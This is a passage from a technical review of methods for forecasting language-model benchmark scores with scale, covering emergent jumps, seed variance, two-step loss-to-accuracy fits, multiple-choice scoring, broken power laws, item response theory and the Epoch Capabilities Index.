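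When the questions were grouped by difficulty, performance on the hardest ones got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest, it improved, then declined, and began to improve again at about the point where the overall score began to rise sharply. Below that point, these opposing trends roughly cancelled out in the overall score. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tasks, but they doubt that every emergent task would show it clearly.

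They attribute the early decline on hard questions to a misleading shortcut. One question asks which way heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18% and favoured others, including the one that would be right without the "not" (29%). Models that learn to recognise the topic before they learn to handle the negation will get worse at such questions for a while.

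However, Wu and Lo measured difficulty by how well the models below the take-off point did on each question, so a question may count as "easy" only because small models are biased toward its correct answer. Their example of an easy question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which most people would not know. The options run from 90% down to 30%, and the small models' probabilities fall in the same order: 44%, 30%, 17% and 9%. These models may be biased toward the first option or the largest number. If such a bias strengthens and then fades as models grow, performance will rise and then fall on questions where the bias matches the correct answer, and fall and then rise on the others. The two groups of questions would then show opposite trends even if they required the same amount of knowledge. Estimating difficulty from a separate set of models, or from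 the content of the questions, would help rule this out.

Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard groups, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU this average predicted the jump, whereas an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they had located the threshold by eye on the full curve and chosen the shapes of the fitted curves to suit the pattern they had already seen, which a forecaster working before the jump could not have done.

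### One training run per size

Most scaling curves have a single training run at each size. A run's result depends partly on its random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, those that had learned a method that worked on longer sequences and those that had not.

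As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The average over many runs would rise steadily through 18, 36, 54 and 72%. A researcher who trained one model per size would see only scores of 0% or 90%, and would have a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump between them, though the size at which it occurred would vary.

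The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split. They also found one truly abrupt change. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer (the components that relate tokens to one another). At that minimum size, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared, even though most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. A curve with one run per size would therefore tend to overstate the size of the smallest model that can learn the task.

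Repeating the full training of a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by taking Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, resetting the last layers to random values 80 times, and training each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's copies split into two clusters, one with accuracy near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored about 25% or higher. The loss on the MMLU answers also showed the split, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text had only one peak.

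A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model isn't producing valid answers. The two Qwen clusters therefore differed mainly in whether the copies had relearned the answer format, and only secondarily in what they knew. Failure to learn the format may also contribute to the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, since a model can't show its knowledge there until it has learned to match letters to options. It is unknown whether full training runs of much larger models split in the same way.

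Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes within individual training runs. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but after about 230 to 250 training passes, the average length of correctly formed words began to jump, from roughly 1.5 characters to 2.5. Several other word statistics shifted at the same time. Hong and Hong take this as evidence of a real reorganisation because their measures are continuous. But all of these measures depend on first sorting words into correct and incorrect by an all-or-nothing rule, so a three-letter word counts as correct only if all three letters fit. A smooth improvement in predicting characters might therefore produce the same jump.

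### How to recognise a real discontinuity

Results on a single set of equally difficult items can't show whether a sudden jump in score comes from a leap in ability or from the items having similar difficulties. Accuracy depends on the product a(θ − z), where θ is ability, z is item difficulty and a is how sharply accuracy rises with ability. A score that goes from 2% to 98% could mean that ability rose by about 2 if a = 4, or by about 8 if a = 1. To tell these apart, an analyst needs easier and harder items that test the same skill.

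In this example, sums with two, three and four digits have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, and all have a discrimination of 4. In one case, four successive models have abilities of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. In the other, ability stays at 0.5 for two models and then jumps to 3.5.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even rise: two-digit sums | 12% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Even rise: three-digit sums | 0% | 12% | 88% | 100% |
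| Even rise: four-digit sums | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Leap: two-digit sums | 12% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Leap: three-digit sums | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Leap: four-digit sums | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |

Testing only three-digit sums would show almost the same jump whether ability rises evenly or leaps. Testing all three lengths distinguishes the two cases, because an even rise produces jumps one after another in order of difficulty, while a leap raises accuracy at every level of difficulty between the same two models.

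GPT-3's results look more like the even rise. In Wei and colleagues' list, three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions only at 175 billion. This is weak evidence, because the larger model is 13 times the size of the smaller one and much could have changed between those sizes. In Du and colleagues' study, scores on four datasets began to rise at the same loss. This is harder to explain by bunching, since the datasets include both exam questions and mathematics problems. They may depend on some shared skill that begins to develop at that point. Even so, the gradual climb afterwards suggests a change in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump.

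Testing models more closely spaced in size would provide a further check. If the items merely have similar difficulties, some models between the two ends of the jump should solve a typical item in about half of repeated attempts. If the discontinuity is real, no model would fall in that middle range, however small the steps in size, and the probability of the correct answer would jump along with accuracy. The analyst also has to estimate ability from items outside the group that jumped, because a scale fitted only to the items that jumped would count the jump as a gain in ability.

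Each model size also needs several training runs. If scores jump at the same size in every run, on items of varied difficulty and under a continuous measure, that is strong evidence of a real discontinuity. If the scores instead form two clusters, and the share of runs in the higher one shifts gradually with size, individual models change abruptly while the expected score changes gradually. A forecaster could then extrapolate the chance that a run lands in the higher cluster and, separately, the score of the runs that do.

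Some researchers also want evidence from inside the model. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue in their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They follow the complexity scientists Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell in asking whether a compact mechanism inside the network accounts for the ability and whether interfering with it changes the behaviour. Researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested this way.

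## Why fitted accuracy curves often fail in a new setting

Even a curve that rises without a jump can mislead a forecaster who extends it to larger models or applies it to models trained on different text. Most forecasts of benchmark accuracy use two fitted curves in sequence, so an error in the first carries over into the second.

### The two-step method and its errors

The first curve predicts a loss L from training compute C, using the scaling law for loss. The second turns that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends:

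Step 1: L = αC^(−β) + γ

Step 2: accuracy = c + a / (1 + exp(−b(L − L₀)))

In the second formula, c is the upper limit of accuracy, and a is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises. A model with a very high loss scores c + a, which should be close to the score from guessing. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between these two levels, and b sets how steep the curve is there.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text as the two targets. In place of compute they used separate terms for parameters and tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. Their L is the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions,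 in bits per byte. For MMLU, the second curve came out as

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

so a model with a very high loss would score 26%, about what guessing gives on four options.

The first step is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the data. The 7-billion-parameter target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest small model, and small errors in the exponents or the floor grow over that distance. In the second step, small models rarely score near the top of the curve, so there is little data for fitting its upper half. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point, with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100%, to stabilise the fit. Truong and colleagues note that the fitted sigmoid can also depend on the fitting program's starting values, and they avoid this step by using an ability estimated with item response theory.

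To a first approximation, the errors combine as follows:

error in accuracy ≈ (slope of the second curve) × (error in loss) + (error in the second curve)

The same error in loss therefore matters more on some benchmarks than on others. If the first step gives a loss of 0.78 instead of 0.75, the MMLU formula predicts 49% instead of 52%. HellaSwag has a steeper curve, so a loss of 0.70 instead of 0.67 lowers the prediction from 83% to 78%.

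The next table shows the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, each as a percentage of the true value. The middle column is based on the model's true loss, so it contains only the error of the second curve.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
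| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the two errors added up, and the forecast was 10 points too low. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was far off, but accuracy there changes slowly with loss, so little of that error carried over to the accuracy forecast. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the two errors largely cancelled. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that either curve is right, and the errors may not cancel for the next model.

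### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often task scores follow a simple curve in the first place. They reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained for a 2024 study on several public collections of text and tested on 46 tasks, among them HellaSwag, BoolQ and parts of BIG-Bench. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed

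score = a·exp(cL) + b

where L is the loss on held-out text. Plotted against exp(cL), such a score forms a straight line, which a forecaster can easily extend. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way.

The other 28 were irregular. On tasks with inverse scaling, scores got worse as the loss improved. Nonmonotonic curves changed direction, for example by rising and then falling. Some tasks showed no trend, and on others the scores improved but were too scattered for a useful fit. Lourie and colleagues call tasks "breakthrough" when scores stayed low and then climbed steeply, in the shape of a sigmoid.

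The 39% includes only tasks that fit a straight line, so it understates how many tasks some formula could describe. The sigmoid in the two-step method can fit a breakthrough task once there are models on both sides of the climb. But a forecaster who has only the flat part can't tell where the climb will begin, and no sigmoid will help with a task that shows no trend. Lourie and colleagues also note that their data come from only two earlier projects, which may share biases.

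Averages over many tasks tend to be more regular than results on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues found a clear relationship between loss and average error over 17 tasks, even though error on individual tasks was hard to predict. A forecaster may predict an average well without knowing which underlying abilities will improve.

### Different training text, different tests

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it as well as on the model. Researchers who compare models trained on different text need to measure their loss on the same validation text, and the choice of that text can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of text from web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating HellaSwag accuracy to loss. When they measured it on code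 in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better on HellaSwag at the same loss.

The HellaSwag scores were the same in both plots, and only the models' horizontal positions changed. RedPajama includes much more source code than C4, so a model trained on C4 probably has a higher loss on code than a RedPajama model that is equally good at English. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on code.

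The link between loss and capability is much closer when the training text stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how loss on one body of text relates to loss on another, including the text of downstream tasks. They found that the training data determined this relationship. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and a switch from transformers such as Llama to Mamba, which has a very different architecture, generally had little effect. This agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that model size made little difference at a given loss, since they trained all their models on the same data mixture.

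Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss). They rely on it when comparing designs for small models, assuming that if two designs learn from the same text, the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues' evidence is about losses, and accuracy adds further complications.

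Two models with the same loss can score alike on a task even if scores on that task rise and then fall as loss improves. A forecaster who knows this still doesn't know what a model will score at a loss that no model has reached yet.

Details of the test can also alter the curve, even when the training text and the task are nominally the same. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who had tested models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on ten of the same tasks. They show clearly different trends on three of the ten. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues'. The two projects used different testing software, prompts and model architectures, and Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer options, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

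BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' data because their models' losses covered too narrow a range. The other project covered a wider range and showed an improvement. A label such as "trendless" can therefore reflect the choice of models as much as the task. Lourie and colleagues left another task, SIQA, out of their analysis because a version of the testing software had an incorrect answer key.

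### How wrong options affect the score

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss partly because of how multiple-choice questions are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem step by step. A model gives each option a probability as one of all the possible continuations of the text. The tester keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

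The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability of the right option, but whether the model gets the question right also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If one wrong option has 0.6 instead, the model gets it wrong, although its loss on the right answer is the same.

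The invented example below follows one question through three sizes of model.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the right option | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Right option's share among the four | 50% | 33% | 59% |
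| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss improves at each step, but the mark goes from right to wrong and back. The medium model has learned enough about the subject to assign a high probability to a related wrong answer, but not enough to assign a higher one to the right answer. To forecast the mark, one would have to separately predict the probabilities of the right option and its strongest competitor.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a family's scores and the compute used to train each model. On ARC-Challenge, when the score was the log probability of the correct option, this correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities among the listed options, and scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The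 Brier score, though continuous, didn't restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Replacing an all-or-nothing metric with a continuous one may therefore remove a sudden jump in scores but still leave them hard to predict.

As compute increased, the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together. But among cases with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations don't cancel out across a benchmark. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score on that question changes only if one of them was probable enough to rival the right answer, so there is no reason to expect gains and losses to balance.

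The average loss on right answers doesn't determine the average accuracy, but the two can still be closely related if the probabilities of wrong options change in a regular way as models grow. Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy on MMLU to within 1 point for both of their target models, using only the loss on the right answers.

A loss that takes the wrong options into account made the second step more accurate. Given the true loss, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the new loss was harder to predict for a larger model because its values lie so close together. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it falls only from 0.69 to 0.65 as accuracy rises from chance to 83%. With both steps combined, the average error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.2% to 8.4%, and the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%.

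### Falling curves and broken power laws

The probability of a wrong option can also grow faster than that of the right one over a wide range of sizes, so that larger models do worse. In one of the inverse-scaling tasks that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023, the model has to give a famous saying a new ending. Asked to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", a larger model may be more likely to write "fonder" because it has memorised the saying better.

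Extending a falling curve is no safer than extending a rising one. Wu and Lo found that performance on the hardest MMLU questions declined with scale and then recovered. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the decline would have predicted a further decline instead of the recovery.

A more flexible formula can describe such changes of course. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build on the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and other co-authors had proposed in 2022. With a single break, it is

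y = a + bC^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is a loss or an error rate. With the limit a subtracted and logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve consists of two nearly straight lines joined by a bend. The bend is at compute d. The slope is −c₀ before it and −(c₀ + c₁) after it, and a smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind, with three more constants to fit.

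With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any curve that has already been measured. Whether it can predict a break depends on how much of the bend is already visible in the data. Suppose that c₁ is 1 and the largest model so far has used a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs. If the bend is gradual, with f = 1, the last factor already lowers the curve by 9%, which careful measurements could detect. If the bend is sharp, with f = 0.2, the factor lowers the curve by only 0.0002%. Any realistic measurement noise would hide this change, and the best fit would be a power law with no break.

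Caballero and colleagues reach the same conclusion from simulations. Their new formula lets several quantities vary at once, such as model size, training steps and learning rate. They tested it on a task where a small network receives 40 bits and must classify the number of ones among four of them as odd or even. Neither the loss nor the error rate visibly improves for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula extrapolated accurately. But each data point was an average of more than 100 runs, which made faint curvature easier to detect. Even in a simulation without noise, the formula could predict the curve beyond a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

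On real benchmarks, the formula extrapolated more accurately than standard scaling laws and simpler versions of itself for 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks. These tasks are a mild test of how well it predicts breaks. The language results cover loss on ordinary text, predicting a passage's last word, and an average over several common-sense benchmarks, so they include few of the irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found on individual tasks.

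### Where extrapolation has held

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispense with the intermediate loss and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. If Q is 50% and α is 0.3, ten times as much compute raises Q to 71%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 84%. The formula has the same shape as the one for exact-match scoring of long answers, with compute in place of parameters, but Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted their data.

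They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. After fitting it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, they predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (mathematics problems). A broken power law with one break had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the broken power law's extra flexibility brought no overall benefit when extrapolating this far.

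Krajewski and colleagues report that their direct fit also extrapolated better than the two-step method. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step. The results may differ because Bhagia and colleagues' single-step formula had seven constants, fitted to the final results of 16 models, while the direct formula has only two for each benchmark. For their two-step method, Bhagia and colleagues could also fit the second curve, a sigmoid, to about 1,400 measurements taken during training.

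Both groups forecast results for models from the same family as those they had fitted, with the same training text and the same tests. They also avoided results near chance. Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance. Bhagia and colleagues scored each option by the loss on its text, because small models score above chance this way long before they can answer with an option's letter.

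When Bhagia and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, forecasting took much more compute. Accuracy on all the tasks rose sharply at the same stage of training, after about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion one. This suggests that the models were learning the answer format, and no sigmoid fitted the whole course of training. To predict the final MMLU score, the researchers had to use results from about the first half of the smaller target model's training and the first quarter of the larger one's. The forecasts were then accurate to within half a point, but they came too late to inform the decision to start training.

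Large benchmarks with stable scores were easier to forecast. MMLU and HellaSwag each have more than 10,000 questions, and their scores changed little between successive saved copies of a small model. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, and the forecasts for it were poor. Across ten tasks, Bhagia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between how much the loss fluctuated from one saved copy to the next and the error of the second curve. Without one task, Winogrande, the correlation falls to about 0.3. Stable scores therefore suggest that a forecast will be better, but they don't reliably predict how large its error will be.

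Errors also grow with the gap in compute between the small models and the target. With small models that used 3.2% of the target's compute in total, the error on MMLU was 1.3%, but with only 0.1% it was about 12%. Bhagia and colleagues later applied the full set of small models to an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, trained with nearly 600 times the compute of the largest small model. The predictions were still within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa (a test of social common sense), but the errors were larger overall.

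The small models also need careful tuning. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted the scaling law for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, the researchers tried at each size. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations, and got an accurate one only with 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tries the same small number of combinations at every size, the smallest models will tend to fall furthest short of their best loss, and the fitted curve will exaggerate the benefit of size.

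A developer can meet these conditions by training a series of small models for the forecast. Someone who has only the published scores of other companies' models usually can't, because those models differ in training text, tuning and sometimes answer format.

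## Ability scales estimated from many models' results

Published results from many different models can together show how hard each item is, though they are a poor basis for an accuracy curve. An item that few models solve is probably hard, and a model that solves items most others fail is probably strong. Item response theory (IRT) uses these results to estimate model ability and item difficulty on one scale. A forecaster can then plot ability, instead of accuracy, against compute or date.

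### Estimating ability and difficulty together

To judge how hard an item is, we need to know how able the models are that failed it, but to judge the models we need to know how hard the items are. The one-parameter logistic model offers a way out. Suppose that 50 models attempt items A and B. Of these, 15 solve both, 10 solve neither, 22 solve only A and 3 solve only B. For any one model, the chance of solving only A divided by the chance of solving only B is

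P_A(1 − P_B) / [P_B(1 − P_A)] = exp(z_B − z_A)

The model's ability cancels out, so the counts alone give the gap in difficulty. Here 22 models solved only A and 3 solved only B. The ratio is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is 2.0, so B is about two units harder than A. The estimate is rough because so few models solved only B. The gap would be 2.4 if 2 models had solved only B, and 1.7 if 4 had.

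For a table with thousands of items, software adjusts every model's ability and every item's difficulty together until the observed pattern of right and wrong answers is as probable as possible. Some results can be missing from the table, as long as enough models have attempted the same items.

Suppose that three items have difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. In the one-parameter model, the best estimate of an AI model's ability is the value at which its expected number of right answers equals its actual number. If an AI model gets one item right, its estimated ability is 0.9, because at that value its chances of success on the three items are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, which add up to 1.

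The model's ability estimate is the same whichever of the three items it solved. Solving only the hardest is evidence of high ability, but failing the easiest is equally strong evidence of low ability. Difficulty matters here only when models take different tests, as with the two models that both averaged 50%, one on harder items than the other.

If the items on a test differ in discrimination (a in the logistic formula), solving a hard item can count for more than solving an easy one. Each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination, and the best estimate is the ability at which the expected weighted total of right answers equals the actual weighted total. The next table gives the estimates for the same three items under three sets of discriminations, each listed from the easiest item to the hardest.

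| Items solved | Discriminations 1, 1, 1 | Discriminations 0.5, 1, 2 | Discriminations 2, 1, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Hardest only | 0.9 | 3.7 | −0.7 |
| Two easiest | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

When the hardest item discriminates sharply, a weak model would almost never solve it, so the model that solved only this item ranks above the one that solved the other two. When the hardest item discriminates poorly, solving it could easily be luck, and the model's failure on the easy, sharply discriminating item lowers its estimated ability to −0.7. On such a short test, a single lucky guess on a highly discriminating item can badly distort the estimate.

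As with log-odds, a model that gets every item right has no finite ability estimate. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this by combining the results with a prior assumption about which abilities are likely.

The results don't determine the scale's unit or its zero. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The analyst has to fix the unit and the zero by convention, for example by giving one item a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.

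### Choosing items for a new model

Once the items have known difficulties and discriminations, a new model doesn't need to attempt all of them. The information an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

which is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, fifty items at the model's own level give a standard error of 0.28. Fifty items that are four units too easy give 1.06, and it would take about 700 of them to match the precision of the well-chosen fifty.

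In adaptive testing, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. A right answer usually leads to a harder item, and a wrong one to an easier item. Hofmann and colleagues built such a test, called Fluid Benchmarking, for each of six benchmarks and estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 pre-trained models.

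On HellaSwag, adaptive testing of OLMo1-7B stopped once the standard error of its ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Adaptive selection also avoids many faulty items, because these tend to have low discrimination. A set of 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

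Fluid Benchmarking delayed saturation. Over OLMo2-7B's entire training run, training progress had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items and 0.99 with ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen ones. Averaged over all six models and benchmarks, the correlation was 0.85 for accuracy on the complete benchmarks and 0.86 for Fluid Benchmarking with 50 items.

On some benchmarks, all of this improvement comes from the choice of items. With 100 random HellaSwag items, the correlation averaged 0.88 for both accuracy and ability, while selecting the items adaptively raised the correlation for ability to 0.98. On GSM8K, switching from accuracy to ability without changing how the items were chosen lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.60. An ability scale therefore doesn't guarantee a clearer trend if most items are uninformative.

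Items that none of the 102 models solved all have the same maximum difficulty, because the results provide no basis for ranking them. A new model stronger than all 102 would soon reach these items, and the scale couldn't measure its lead accurately. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item parameters regularly with results from newer models.

### Ability as a function of training compute

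Truong and colleagues used ability to forecast which training text would produce the best model. They took their data from DataDecide, which trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on each of 25 mixtures of text. The data included 6,612 saved copies of models and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters using models trained on five of the mixtures. For models trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from 50 adaptively chosen questions per benchmark.

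That is 500 questions per model, 98.7% fewer than the full set. The paper reports a 99.9% reduction, which would be correct for 50 questions in total.

They scored each question by the probability that the model gave to the text of the correct option, adjusted for its length, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. In simulations, these scores from two models were enough to recover the difficulties of 100 questions almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong marks required at least 64 models. But the simulation made the task very easy, because the simulated probabilities followed the logistic model with a random error of only 0.01. At a probability of 0.73, an error of this size changes the estimated gap between ability and difficulty by only 0.05. Real results depart further from the logistic model, for instance when an AI model does much better on one topic than another.

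On all ten benchmarks, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ ≈ a log C + b

where a and b are fitted constants. To forecast a larger model's result, Truong and colleagues extend this line and then average the predicted success probabilities over the questions. The straight line doesn't by itself settle whether returns diminish, since each further unit of ability requires the same multiple of compute.

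They tested the method by using it to predict which of two text mixtures would give higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On MMLU and both parts of ARC, the ability method did about as well as the two-step method applied to the same answer probabilities. It did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa, but found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Truong and colleagues attribute these failures to the questions being too alike. On BoolQ, the standard deviation was 0.19 for difficulty and 0.14 for discrimination, compared with 0.55 and 0.61 on ARC-Challenge. Similar difficulty alone doesn't explain the failures, because equally difficult questions can be very informative about models at that level. The questions must also have discriminated poorly or been far from the models' level. HellaSwag worked well for Hofmann and colleagues, whose test models had 2.8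 to 65 billion parameters, so its usefulness may depend on which models are tested.

An ability estimated on easy questions can also predict results on hard ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark by difficulty, estimated ability from the easy half, and predicted the scaling curve on the hard half. They also used ability estimated on ARC Easy to predict the curve on ARC-Challenge. They measured the average absolute gap between the predicted and actual curves. They conclude that ability transfers between sets of questions that test the same thing.

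The abilities estimated on the two parts of ARC correlated at 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on almost any test. The correlation between abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME was 0.80 among 12 much stronger models. Predicting results on the hard questions also requires knowing how difficult they are, so other models must already have attempted them, and the method cannot forecast results on a newly written benchmark.

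Truong and colleagues used those 12 models to test forecasts of whether a model will succeed at least once in many attempts at the same question. If its chance of success on each attempt is P, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^k. With P = 1%, this gives 63% for 100 attempts. But there is a 61% chance that the first 50 attempts all fail, and putting the observed success rate of zero into the formula would then predict no chance of success in any number of attempts. IRT instead uses the model's results on other questions to estimate a small but positive chance. Its curves were more accurate than those based on observed rates for nearly every model and benchmark, although the test had only 120 questions and nine of the models were built on Alibaba's Qwen family.

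Truong and colleagues regard the method as a complement to ordinary scaling laws. When a benchmark's average answer probability already rises smoothly, estimating item parameters may not be worth the extra work. Difficulties measured under one testing setup may also be wrong for another, such as one with a different prompt or answer format.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For many benchmarks, developers publish only an overall score, so nobody outside can build a table of items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were a single item:

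score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C now stands for the model's capability instead of its training compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α is smaller if the benchmark's items vary more in difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind jointly developed the method with funding from DeepMind, and Epoch uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

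The paper's data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but include only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs have no score. Models tested on more than one benchmark link the available scores. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
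| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 73% | – | 1 |
| C | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| D | – | 50% | 2 |
| E | – | 73% | 3 |

Model C's scores have log-odds of 1 and −1, so the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. This puts model E three units above model A, although no benchmark was used to test both. Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates or training compute.

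A benchmark's slope determines the range over which it can separate models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same rise takes about 13 points.

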